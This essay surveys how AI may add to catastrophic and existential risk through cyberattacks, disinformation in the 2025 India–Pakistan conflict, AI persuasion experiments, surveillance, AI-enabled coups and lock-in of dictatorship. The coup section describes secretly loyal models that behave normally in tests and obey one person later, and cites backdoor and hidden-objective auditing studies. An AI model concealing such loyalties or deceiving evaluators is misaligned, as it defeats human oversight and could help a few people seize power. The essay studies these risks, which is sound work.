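Expert surveys can make cyberattacks seem more likely to cause human extinction than they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks within five years above 10%, even with practical safeguards in place. But that category combines cyberattacks with biological and other weapons, and a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An attack ten times as expensive as NotPetya would count as a catastrophe even if it killed no one.

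Cyberattacks probably add more to the risk of extinction by making another disaster worse than by the damage they do directly. NotPetya interrupted vaccine production at the drug company Merck, which would have mattered far more during a pandemic. A blackout in a country already short of food could stop the trains that carry its grain. An attack on a rival's grid could also start a war, especially if the victim blamed the wrong state or found the same intruders in its nuclear command network. The US and British governments took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, but a government whose capital had lost power might assign blame sooner.

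## Disinformation: the May 2025 India–Pakistan conflict and the damage to collective decisions

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for about 88 hours, and fabricated news about the fighting reached millions of people as it happened. The crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May Indian forces struck nine sites across the border, and both sides then used drones, missiles and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025).

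Indian television channels falsely announced that Pakistan's army had staged a coup, that Indian troops had taken Islamabad and that the Indian navy had attacked the port of Karachi. Khan, Raj and Khan, who collected 1,200 posts about the conflict for a Washington think tank, traced a picture of the supposed attack on Karachi to a 2023 naval exercise and found that an Indian cabinet minister had shared it (*Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, 2025). According to South Asian Voices, the navy later said that it had prepared for a strike but never attacked the city. In Pakistan, the army's chief spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, claimed on national television that Indian missiles had hit Indian territory. Indian officials and fact-checkers rejected this, according to Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025).

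Chaudhry also appeared in the best-known deepfake, which altered footage of a 2024 press conference so that he seemed to admit that Pakistan had lost two aircraft. Nighat Dad, who runs a Pakistani digital rights group, told reporters that the lip movements were nearly perfect and that only the dialect and some mispronounced words showed it was fake. RNZ (2025) reports that the clip reached television debates before anyone debunked it. An AI-generated picture of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi got 9.6 million views on X. Most of the fakes were much cruder. Khan, Raj and Khan found that people mainly reused old footage, including scenes from Gaza and a plane crash in Philadelphia, and passed off video games as combat.

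Nobody seems to have measured how many people believed these stories. View counts include people who scrolled past or laughed. Some people spread the stories without caring whether they were true. One Hindu nationalist account with more than 460,000 followers on X posted, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it". Corrections were scarce. Of the 437 posts on X that Khan, Raj and Khan examined, only 73, or one in six, carried a Community Note, a correction that the site's users write and rate.

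The two governments did little to calm the situation. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that India's press bureau corrected at least seven false claims, but Pakistan lifted a ban on X that had lasted more than a year, and officials then praised Pakistani users for countering Indian propaganda. Several Indian channels described a teacher killed by shelling in Poonch district as a terrorist. *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (Global Voices, 2026) reports that in June a court there ordered the police to open a case against two broadcasters.

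### Whether the false reports made the fighting worse

Khan, Raj and Khan conclude that disinformation contributed to the escalation, but their evidence is a collection of posts that people could see online. It does not show what ministers and generals believed when they chose their targets. Showing a causal link would require records of those decisions, and neither government has published any.

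The public evidence mostly suggests that both governments acted with restraint. According to the Stimson Center, they tried to limit escalation and made fewer open nuclear threats than in many of their earlier crises. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, find no public evidence that Pakistan began preparing to use nuclear weapons in 2025 or in any of the earlier crises they studied. Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he knows the system well but has a reason to present it as responsible. American officials did receive what CNN called alarming intelligence on 9 May, but they have not explained what it was, and nothing connects it to fake news.

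The clearest case of a falsehood making matters worse was an official denial. On the night of 7 May Pakistan appears to have sent drones and missiles against several places in India, and India hit Pakistani air defences the next morning in reply. Pakistan's military spokesmen denied their side's attack, so the Indian reply looked to the Pakistani public like fresh aggression. Some members of the country's elite complained privately that their government should have hit back sooner. The denial increased the pressure on Pakistan's commanders to strike again, even though they knew what they had launched.

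Yusuf and Zeb see similar pressure in India, where television commentators called for a "final war". They describe the government as caught in a commitment trap, no longer able to back down without humiliation. But false stories can also relieve pressure. Both governments declared victory in 2025, and people who think they have won have less reason to demand another strike. Yusuf and Zeb argue that in the 2019 crisis, India's false claims made it easier for Pakistan's leaders to resist domestic calls for further action.

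Claims about nuclear sites were potentially the most dangerous. Some reports claimed that India had destroyed a Pakistani nuclear base, and on 12 May several prominent accounts posted nearly identical stories about a radiation leak. The fighting had stopped by then, and a government can normally check whether one of its own bases has been destroyed. A forged report would be more dangerous if a cyberattack had cut communications with the base at the same time.

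Yusuf and Zeb count six militarised crises between the two countries since their nuclear tests of 1998, or one every four and a half years. At that rate there will be about 16 more by 2100. If disinformation raised the chance of nuclear war in each from 1% to 1.2%, and one such war in 10,000 killed everyone, it would add roughly

$$16 \times 0.002 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.000003$$

or about 1 in 300,000, to the risk of extinction. Both of the assumed probabilities are invented. On the same assumptions, the chance of a nuclear war would rise by about 3 percentage points, and even a small one would kill tens of millions of people. Disinformation could therefore be a serious cause of mass death while adding very little to the risk of extinction.

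### AI as a risk factor for bad decisions

False information can also contribute to catastrophe slowly, when a society knows of a danger but fails for years to deal with it because people cannot agree on the facts. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are mainly concerned with this process. They argue that social media companies earn more from advertising when people stay longer, so the companies train software to show whatever keeps people's attention, which is often something that makes them angry. Angry users become more polarised and share more falsehoods, and politicians and foreign governments exploit the division. Elected representatives then find it harder to compromise, and laws against serious dangers fail to pass.

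Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw a diagram with arrows from social media to poor political decisions in general, and directly to biological and environmental risk, because stopping an epidemic or cutting emissions depends on what millions of people do. Another arrow, from AI to social media, represents deliberate disinformation campaigns. The diagram has no direct arrow from social media to nuclear weapons. It connects AI to nuclear war through rivalry between states, although in the text they also name nuclear war as a danger that false information could worsen. A direct arrow would represent effects like the public pressure in India and Pakistan in 2025.

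Some links in the diagram are better supported than others. For example, researchers have documented that companies rank posts by how much attention they attract, but it is much harder to show that this ranking caused a parliament to reject a particular law.

Disinformation threatens what several researchers call epistemic security, a society's capacity to reach well-founded decisions. In a 2020 report for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues listed several threats to it: people have too little attention for the information they receive, groups cut themselves off from outside views, some people spread falsehoods on purpose or by mistake, and trustworthy sources become hard to identify. A society can lose this capacity without believing many lies. If people learn that any video may be fake, they may also reject real ones, an effect known as the liar's dividend. In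 a nuclear crisis, a leader might dismiss a rival's genuine ceasefire offer as a deepfake.

Poor epistemic security would weaken the response to nearly every hazard at once, so it could matter even if its effect on each response were small. Nobody can measure epistemic security well enough to say how much it has fallen, or how much of the fall AI caused.

### How well AI persuades

The evidence about persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model that argued for it. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted about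 something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have written in their place. None of the human persuaders reliably did better than the AI average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, people who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7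 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart, so a propagandist using such a model would lose little persuasive power by lying.

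When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. If one voter in 20 had such a conversation, the lasting change in average opinion would be about a tenth of a point. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but these experiments did not test that.

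The participants had also agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them. Someone running a real campaign has to get people to talk to a chatbot for a quarter of an hour, while opponents try to do the same. The experiments concerned ordinary policy questions, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI could persuade a president to go to war or a country to abandon a quarantine.

Persuasive AI can also help people reason better. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a language model argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Participants' belief in the theories fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Later work by Costello and others found that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. The effect on public knowledge will depend heavily on who runs the models and what they instruct the models to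 argue.

### Why sceptics expect small effects

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study how people consume news, argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. The internet already held far more false stories than anyone could read, so they thought demand limited the effect of misinformation more than supply did. Most people get most of their news from established outlets, and those who seek out false stories usually agree with them beforehand. Better fakes would add little, because a misleading caption on a real photograph already works. The recycled footage of 2025 fits that argument well.

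Exposure to falsehoods is also uneven. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that during the 2016 US election, 1% of the Twitter users in their sample accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. Gregory Eady and colleagues found that exposure to posts by Russian government trolls in the same campaign was similarly concentrated, and they detected no connection between seeing the posts and changing one's views or vote.

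AI has not obviously made disinformation more damaging in elections. The Alan Turing Institute counted 27 pieces of AI-generated content that spread widely during the British, French and European elections of 2024, and found no evidence that they changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI in elections worldwide that year. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI. These elections took place before the newest models, and the studies mostly concern posts and videos, not long conversations with a chatbot.

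The sceptics' evidence is strong on everyday politics but weaker on crises. Demand for news jumps when missiles are falling and officials are silent, and people who would normally wait for an established outlet may find it repeating the same rumours. Averages across millions of voters are also a poor guide to a decision that a dozen people make overnight. A false report that 99.9% of the public ignored could still be dangerous if a defence minister believed it.

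### Vaccines and warming

Vaccines are an easier case than nuclear war for studying whether false information could make a society fail over many years. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much Facebook posts reduced Americans' willingness to take a Covid-19 vaccine in early 2021. Posts that fact-checkers had marked as false lowered it by 0.05 percentage points. Other posts that encouraged doubt, many of them factually accurate, lowered it by about 2.3 points because far more people saw them, so banning false statements would have removed very little of the harm. One of the most viewed of these posts was a newspaper story about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination.

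Two percentage points can matter when a country is close to stopping an outbreak. Suppose a disease has an $R_0$ of 5, and a vaccine blocks infection completely. If a share $v$ of people take it, each case at first infects

$$R = 5 \times (1 - v)$$

others. With 81% vaccinated, $R$ is 0.95 and the outbreak dies out. With 79%, $R$ is 1.05, and in the simple model used earlier for pandemics the disease would eventually infect about 2% of the population.

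Even if disinformation persuaded half the world to refuse an effective vaccine, the other half, more than 4 billion people, would survive the disease. To contribute much to extinction, disinformation would have to stop nearly everyone from protecting themselves, or stop governments from developing a vaccine at all. It could do more harm before a vaccine existed, when people's safety depended on their neighbours staying at home.

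Climate disinformation has a longer history. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes found that about 80% of the oil company ExxonMobil's internal documents that took a position accepted that people were warming the planet, but 81% of its newspaper advertisements on the subject expressed doubt. The company disputes their analysis. An experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues suggests that such doubt can offset accurate information. Telling Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree on the cause of warming raised their estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points, but also showing them a misleading petition cancelled nearly all of the gain.

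It is much harder to say how much this delayed action. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that social media makes the problem worse, but they don't measure the effect. In a survey of 125 countries published in 2024, 89% of people wanted their governments to do more about global warming, so disbelief is probably not the main obstacle in most places. There are other obstacles: cutting emissions costs money, oil companies lobby against it, and each country gains if others do the work.

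Even if disinformation delayed climate action by 25 years, a generous estimate, it would add about 0.5°C of warming at UNEP's rate of about 0.1°C for every five years of emissions. That would harm a great many people, but warming would rise from 2.8°C to 3.3°C, still far below the level at which humid heat would begin to make some regions unlivable. The delay would matter more for extinction if the climate proved far more sensitive than scientists expect.

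## Surveillance, AI-assisted coups and permanent dictatorship

Nearly everybody might survive a permanent world dictatorship, but it would still be an existential catastrophe because humanity would lose most of its future prospects. Even the deadliest dictatorships have left most of their subjects alive. In his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the Khmer Rouge had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime, and that 75% of Cambodia's population was still alive after three years of its rule. At the same death rate, 6.2 billion people would survive today, over a million times the 5,000-survivor threshold for extinction.

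A ranking by extinction alone therefore gives permanent dictatorship almost no weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse of AI adds a 1% chance of such a dictatorship this century, and that one in 1,000 such dictatorships ends in extinction. By this route, misuse would add 0.001 percentage points to the risk of extinction but 1 percentage point to the risk of existential catastrophe.

People may disagree about whether to use the larger figure. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. He also imagines a regime that needs little violence because it uses drugs or genetic engineering to make people docile. Its subjects might be content, and some readers will doubt that this would be as bad as extinction.

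### How past dictatorships ended

Caplan separates totalitarian governments, which try to remake human nature and control nearly all of life, from authoritarian ones, which mostly want to stay in power. Authoritarian rule has often lasted a long time, but the main totalitarian regimes did not last, and Caplan asks whether that was inherent in the system or a matter of luck. He has few cases, since the Soviet bloc fell together and counts as roughly one observation.

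Popular revolt has rarely ended totalitarian rule. Stalin and Mao stayed secure in power while millions of their subjects starved, and both ruled until they died. Hitler had no serious opposition inside Germany, and it took a world war to remove him. Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy.

The Soviet and Chinese regimes changed because later leaders did not want to continue as before. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work largely for themselves. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms escaped his control and ended the Soviet Union. Caplan argues that such leaders lost faith partly because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact with those countries, but then it stops learning from them, and eventually its neighbours become strong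 enough to overthrow it.

This problem would disappear if no free countries were left. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have nothing better to compare it with. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the 20th century was.

### Whether surveillance would make a regime last

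Better surveillance makes it easier to catch dissidents, but Caplan doubts it would make totalitarianism last longer. The later Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The people who threaten such a regime are party members who privately doubt it and keep quiet until they reach the top. East Germany is evidence for his view. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, one for every 180 people, and a vast network of informers. The regime still collapsed that autumn, after Moscow declined to save it and its own leaders hesitated to shoot protesters.

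Caplan worried more about technology, such as brain scans, that could expose private doubts, and about genetic screening of party members. Longer-lived leaders could also help a regime survive, because it would rarely have to choose a successor. He wrote long before language models, which may offer a cheaper way to look for doubters. If a small model can process a million words for 10 cents, processing 10,000 words a day from each of 1.4 billion people would cost about $500 million a year, which a large state could easily afford.

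Even a regime that reads everything people write can misjudge what they believe. Suppose a party has 100 million members, 1% of whom are secret sceptics, and that software classifies 95% of both sceptics and loyalists correctly. It would flag 950,000 sceptics along with 4.95 million loyalists, and miss 50,000 sceptics. Purging everyone it flagged would remove about five loyalists for every sceptic. The sceptics it missed would probably include those best at hiding their views, and one of them might become the next leader.

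### The system in Xinjiang

China's policing of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang is the best-documented example of mass digital surveillance used for repression. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse engineered a phone app that police used to connect to a database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform combined personal records with data from checkpoints, cameras and police visits, and flagged people for police to investigate. Its grounds for suspicion included unusually high electricity use and having certain apps, such as WhatsApp. Much of its logic was simple, such as flagging anyone who drove a car registered to someone else.

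According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps and put another 706 in criminal detention, together two-thirds of those flagged. Outside researchers estimate that the camps held a million people or more. The Chinese government called the camps vocational training centres and said they prevented terrorism.

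The software found suspects, but people had to do nearly everything else. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese policy in Xinjiang, counted about 90,000 advertised security jobs in a single year. Some of the people involved did not cooperate. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that Wang Yongzhi, the official in charge of one county, had quietly released more than 7,000 camp inmates before the party removed and prosecuted him. A member of the Chinese political establishment gave the newspaper over 400 pages of internal documents. The technology also failed at times. In 2019, a Dutch security researcher found that a facial-recognition company had left a database of about 2.5 million people in Xinjiang open to anyone on the internet.

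Xinjiang has about 25 million inhabitants, or 0.3% of humanity, and the rest of the Chinese state supplied the money and staff to control it. A world dictatorship would have no outside support. The case shows that a state can use software that flags people as suspicious to detain them on an enormous scale. It is much weaker evidence that surveillance could keep a regime's own officials loyal for generations.

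### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs other people to run the state and put down uprisings, and those people can refuse. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and within three hours 190 legislators had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the constitutional court removed Yoon from office, it credited the resistance of citizens and the passivity of soldiers and police with making that vote possible.

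Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove a leader's need for human cooperation, even in established democracies. A head of government or a general could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that person. Each replacement might look like a way to save money. Once machines did enough of these jobs, the leader could ignore a court or cancel an election without persuading anyone to help.

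The systems might also be secretly loyal to someone. An executive or engineer at an AI company could train a model to behave normally in tests and follow that person's orders later. If the model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. There is some evidence that hidden instructions can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The task was much simpler than staging a coup, but a secretly loyal model would need the same kind of concealment.

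Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about a small group with exclusive access to the best models. Its members could have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers while everyone else relied on weaker systems. They could use this advantage to gain influence gradually and might not need an army until late in the process.

The proposed safeguards aim to make AI systems refuse, as people sometimes do:

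- AI companies would write and enforce rules against helping anyone take power illegally, and would apply them to their own executives.
- Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties, with access to the training data as well as the finished model.
- Several organisations would have access to the most capable systems, so that no single group had a monopoly.
- Governments would set rules for their own use of AI and buy it for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

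*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) provides evidence that auditing can work. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. But the teams knew there was something to find, and nobody was trying to obstruct the audit.

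Using several suppliers helps if their failures are independent. If each of five suppliers had a 10% chance of a secret loyalty, the chance that at least three of them did would be

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.009$$

or just under 1%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. The benefit shrinks if the suppliers build on the same underlying model. Sharing access also conflicts with the advice of many biosecurity experts, who want companies to keep their strongest models closed. Governments could ease the conflict by giving courts, legislatures and outside auditors access without releasing the models to the public.

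The safeguards are weakest against a government that has already decided to break them, because it may control the auditors. They would therefore have to be in place before machines replace much of the army and civil service. No government has yet replaced its soldiers and police with machines, so there is still time to write the rules. A coup by AI would also be risky for the person who ordered it. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it. An attempted misuse could therefore end with humans losing control of the AI.

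### Rival states

A coup in one country does not create a world dictatorship. Sienicki and Sienicki say that concentrated power alone is not enough to establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that one must also explain why attempts to correct it fail. Other states could shelter exiles, support the opposition or show that a better life is possible.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe how one country might overcome its rivals. If AI made growth speed up continually, a small lead could turn into a large one. A country one year ahead of a rival on the same growth path has an economy 19% larger if both economies double every four years, but four times as large if they double every six months. The leader might also claim minerals, energy sites or parts of space before others saw their value.

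Caplan considered a similar possibility and thought that modern communications would make it very hard for one country to keep a breakthrough to itself long enough to subdue the others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even superhuman AI would struggle to defeat, and others who expect spies to erode any lead. But Rendall and colleagues add that a government that merely feared losing its deterrent might be quicker to use it in a crisis. An attempt at world domination could therefore fail and still cause a nuclear war.

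Caplan's own estimates depend heavily on whether rival states survive. These are his probabilities that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more:

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
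| Only one country remains | 25% |

Caplan's estimated probability is 250 times as high if the world has one country as it is if the number of countries doesn't fall, but only about three times as high if governments regulate genetic screening as it is if parents choose. He calls the figures guesswork and offers them mainly to make disagreements clearer. His 5% over 1,000 years averages about 0.5% per century, but his estimate for this century would presumably be lower because he expects world government to take centuries to emerge. Martin also considers stable totalitarianism implausible, and thinks somewhat more authoritarian government is likelier but would not be an existential catastrophe.

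### A long dictatorship and a permanent one

Even Caplan's 1,000 years is short compared with the future that humanity might otherwise have. If a regime has the same chance $h$ of falling every year, its chance of lasting $T$ years is

$$P(\text{lasts } T \text{ years}) = (1-h)^T$$

| Chance of falling each year | Even odds of lasting | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 1 in 23,000 |
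| 0.1% | 690 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 690,000 years | 99.9% |

A regime would need an annual risk of collapse of about one in a million, 10,000 times lower than 1%, to have roughly even odds of surviving for 690,000 years. No human institution has been nearly that stable, and the risk would have to stay low through every change of leader, technology and climate.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that AI as capable as people could make such stability feasible. Computers can store many exact copies of a founder's goals and correct errors as they appear, and AI systems that do not age could go on enforcing those goals. This would solve Caplan's succession problem without keeping any human leader alive. They claim that such institutions could probably pursue their goals for millions of years, and plausibly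 trillions, though nobody has yet run a complex computer system for even a century. They also assume that the institution already has enough power to defend itself, so their argument does not cover how it would gain that power. The argument also requires AI systems that interpret the founder's wishes correctly in circumstances the founder never imagined.

In the forum discussion *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, one participant asked for any plausible account of oppression lasting more than a hundred generations. Another suggested that a world government could use genetic engineering to make people much more docile, and that the change might then sustain itself. That is possible, but the government would first have to survive long enough to do it.

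For some purposes, it matters little whether a dictatorship is strictly permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that if a revolution against a stable world regime remained possible but very unlikely, humanity would keep its potential in a strict sense but still lose most of what it could expect from the future. By contrast, a dictatorship that fell after 500 years would be horrific for everyone who lived under it, but their descendants could recover.

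A long dictatorship could also change the risk of extinction while it lasted. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such a government might miss the first signs of a pandemic. But it might respond forcefully once it took the danger seriously, as Stalin did when he built nuclear weapons very quickly. A single world government would also have no foreign rival to fight. It is unclear whether these effects would raise or lower the risk overall.

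### Surveillance as protection against misuse

Fear of the other kinds of misuse could help a dictatorship to emerge. If a few people with a language model could build a pandemic virus, governments would have a strong reason to watch laboratories, computers and private messages. Martin describes how surveillance that is necessary to stop such people could suffer "mission creep", with officials extending it to critics and opponents. Martin concludes that preventing such attacks and preventing dictatorship seem to call for contradictory policies.

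Caplan goes further and warns that exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. He argues for moderation largely from the history of economic policy, where countries that did little about poverty often grew rich anyway. This history is a weak guide to handling pathogens, because a society may not survive to learn from its mistake. He accepts that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil.

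The conflict is smaller for narrow measures than for general surveillance. Checking who orders synthetic DNA requires records only on the people and organisations that buy it, and better air filters require no information about anyone. Scanning every private message gives a government a tool it could use against any opponent. Laws can require a warrant or make the power expire after a few years, though a government that has captured the courts and parliament can ignore both limits.

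Whether a ranking counts only extinction or all existential catastrophes affects which measures look worthwhile. If a worldwide surveillance programme cut the chance of extinction this century by 0.1 percentage points but raised the chance of permanent dictatorship by 0.2 points, it would increase the total risk of existential catastrophe. It would still look like an improvement to anyone who counted only extinction.

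## The Doomsday Clock and other rankings without probabilities

The best-known measure of the danger to humanity is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents a human-made catastrophe. Its keepers set a single time based on nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and AI together. Other popular comparisons rank these threats. Neither the clock nor the rankings give probabilities, so it is hard to tell how informative they are about extinction.

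### How the Clock gets its time

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. When the magazine first put a clock on its cover in 1947, the artist Martyl Langsdorf set it at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hands after talking to other scientists. When he died in 1973, the Bulletin's directors took over. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, whose members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies, now decides in consultation with a Board of Sponsors, which included eight Nobel laureates in 2026. The Science and Security Board meets twice a year, according to Popular Science's *The Doomsday Clock is now closer to midnight than ever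 before*.

The board does not calculate the time. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, describes it as a judgement about whether humanity is safer or in more danger than in earlier years.

The meaning of midnight has also changed. In 1953, after the first hydrogen bomb test, the Bulletin wrote that midnight would strike for "Western civilization". In 2015 its executive director, Kennette Benedict, said the Clock was about the end of civilisation as we know it, while that year's statement referred to threats to the continued existence of humanity. The 2026 statement refers to global catastrophe. The Clock has only one midnight, so its setting does not separate the risk of extinction from the risk of a global catastrophe or a collapse of civilisation.

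### How computers entered the reasons

For its first decades the Clock was mostly about nuclear weapons, though in 1980 the editors also cited crises over resources and irrational conduct by states. The list of dangers has grown considerably since then:

| Year | Minutes or seconds to midnight | Dangers the Bulletin named besides nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5 minutes | Climate change, the life sciences and other new technologies |
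| 2014 | 5 minutes | Cyber weapons and "killer robots" |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | Cyberattacks and advances in AI |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Disinformation, hacking of infrastructure, autonomous weapons |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Information warfare, as a "threat multiplier" |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | Generative AI |

The Bulletin was covering climate change long before 2007. In 1978 it ran a cover story concluding that people were warming the Earth. The 2014 entry comes from a press release by Mecklin (2014), the Bulletin's editor. Gizmodo quotes that year's warning that cyber warfare would challenge international law much as nuclear weapons do. City A.M.'s *Humanity “three minutes to midnight” on the Doomsday clock* reports the concern about AI in 2015.

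In *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blamed "the abuse of information technology" for a loss of public trust in institutions, science and facts. It worried that voters who could not agree on facts would make worse decisions about nuclear weapons and the climate. *It is now 100 seconds to midnight* (2020) described "two simultaneous existential dangers—nuclear war and climate change", made worse by "a threat multiplier, cyber-enabled information warfare". The board used the term "threat multiplier" again in *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021) and gave false information about Covid-19 as an example.

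The Bulletin has never estimated the size of this multiplier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuclear war and climate change would each have a 0.5% chance of causing catastrophe this century without information warfare. If information warfare multiplied both risks by 1.1, it would add 0.1 percentage points in total, a fifth of what either danger adds by itself. If it multiplied both by 3, it would add 2 points, twice as much as the two dangers combined. The 2020 wording is compatible with either case, and the evidence from the fighting between India and Pakistan is too limited to choose between them.

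### The 2026 setting

On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin's website still showed 85 seconds in September.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) discusses nuclear, climate, biological and AI dangers, in that order. On nuclear weapons, the board cited three conflicts involving nuclear-armed states, a growing arms race and the approaching end of New START. On climate, it cited record carbon dioxide levels and called governments' responses "profoundly destructive". The biological dangers it listed were mirror life, AI-aided design of pathogens, state weapons programmes and the decline of public health agencies in the United States. The board thought this decline was perhaps the most immediate concern.

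The board's concerns about AI itself were mostly misuse and unreliability. They included models that make things up, the use of AI by the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces, and the repeal of a US executive order on AI safety. As in 2020, the board treated corrupted information as something that stops societies from dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Two years earlier, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), it had described the idea that AI could be an existential risk as highly contested.

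The order of the dangers is probably not a ranking. The board gave them no weights, and the order roughly follows the Bulletin's long-standing areas of work. The board used its most extreme language for mirror life, which it said could disrupt all life on Earth, but listed it after floods and heatwaves. Someone ordering the same list by the chance of extinction might well put mirror life higher.

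The board also described the rise of autocracy as a "threat accelerant" rather than an existential threat in itself, because autocratic leaders cooperate less and face less scrutiny. The board was writing about present-day governments and did not consider whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Objections to the Clock

Nobody can convert seconds on the Clock into risk. In 1991, after the Cold War, the directors set it at 17 minutes to midnight, which was outside the range shown in the original design. In 2026 it was set at 85 seconds. If risk is inversely proportional to the time left, the danger in 2026 would be 1,020 ÷ 85 = 12 times that of 1991. If risk instead rises in a straight line from zero at 17 minutes to certainty at midnight, it would be 92% in 2026. The settings fit both assumptions equally well. The smallest moves,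 such as the one-second change in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025), are particularly hard to interpret.

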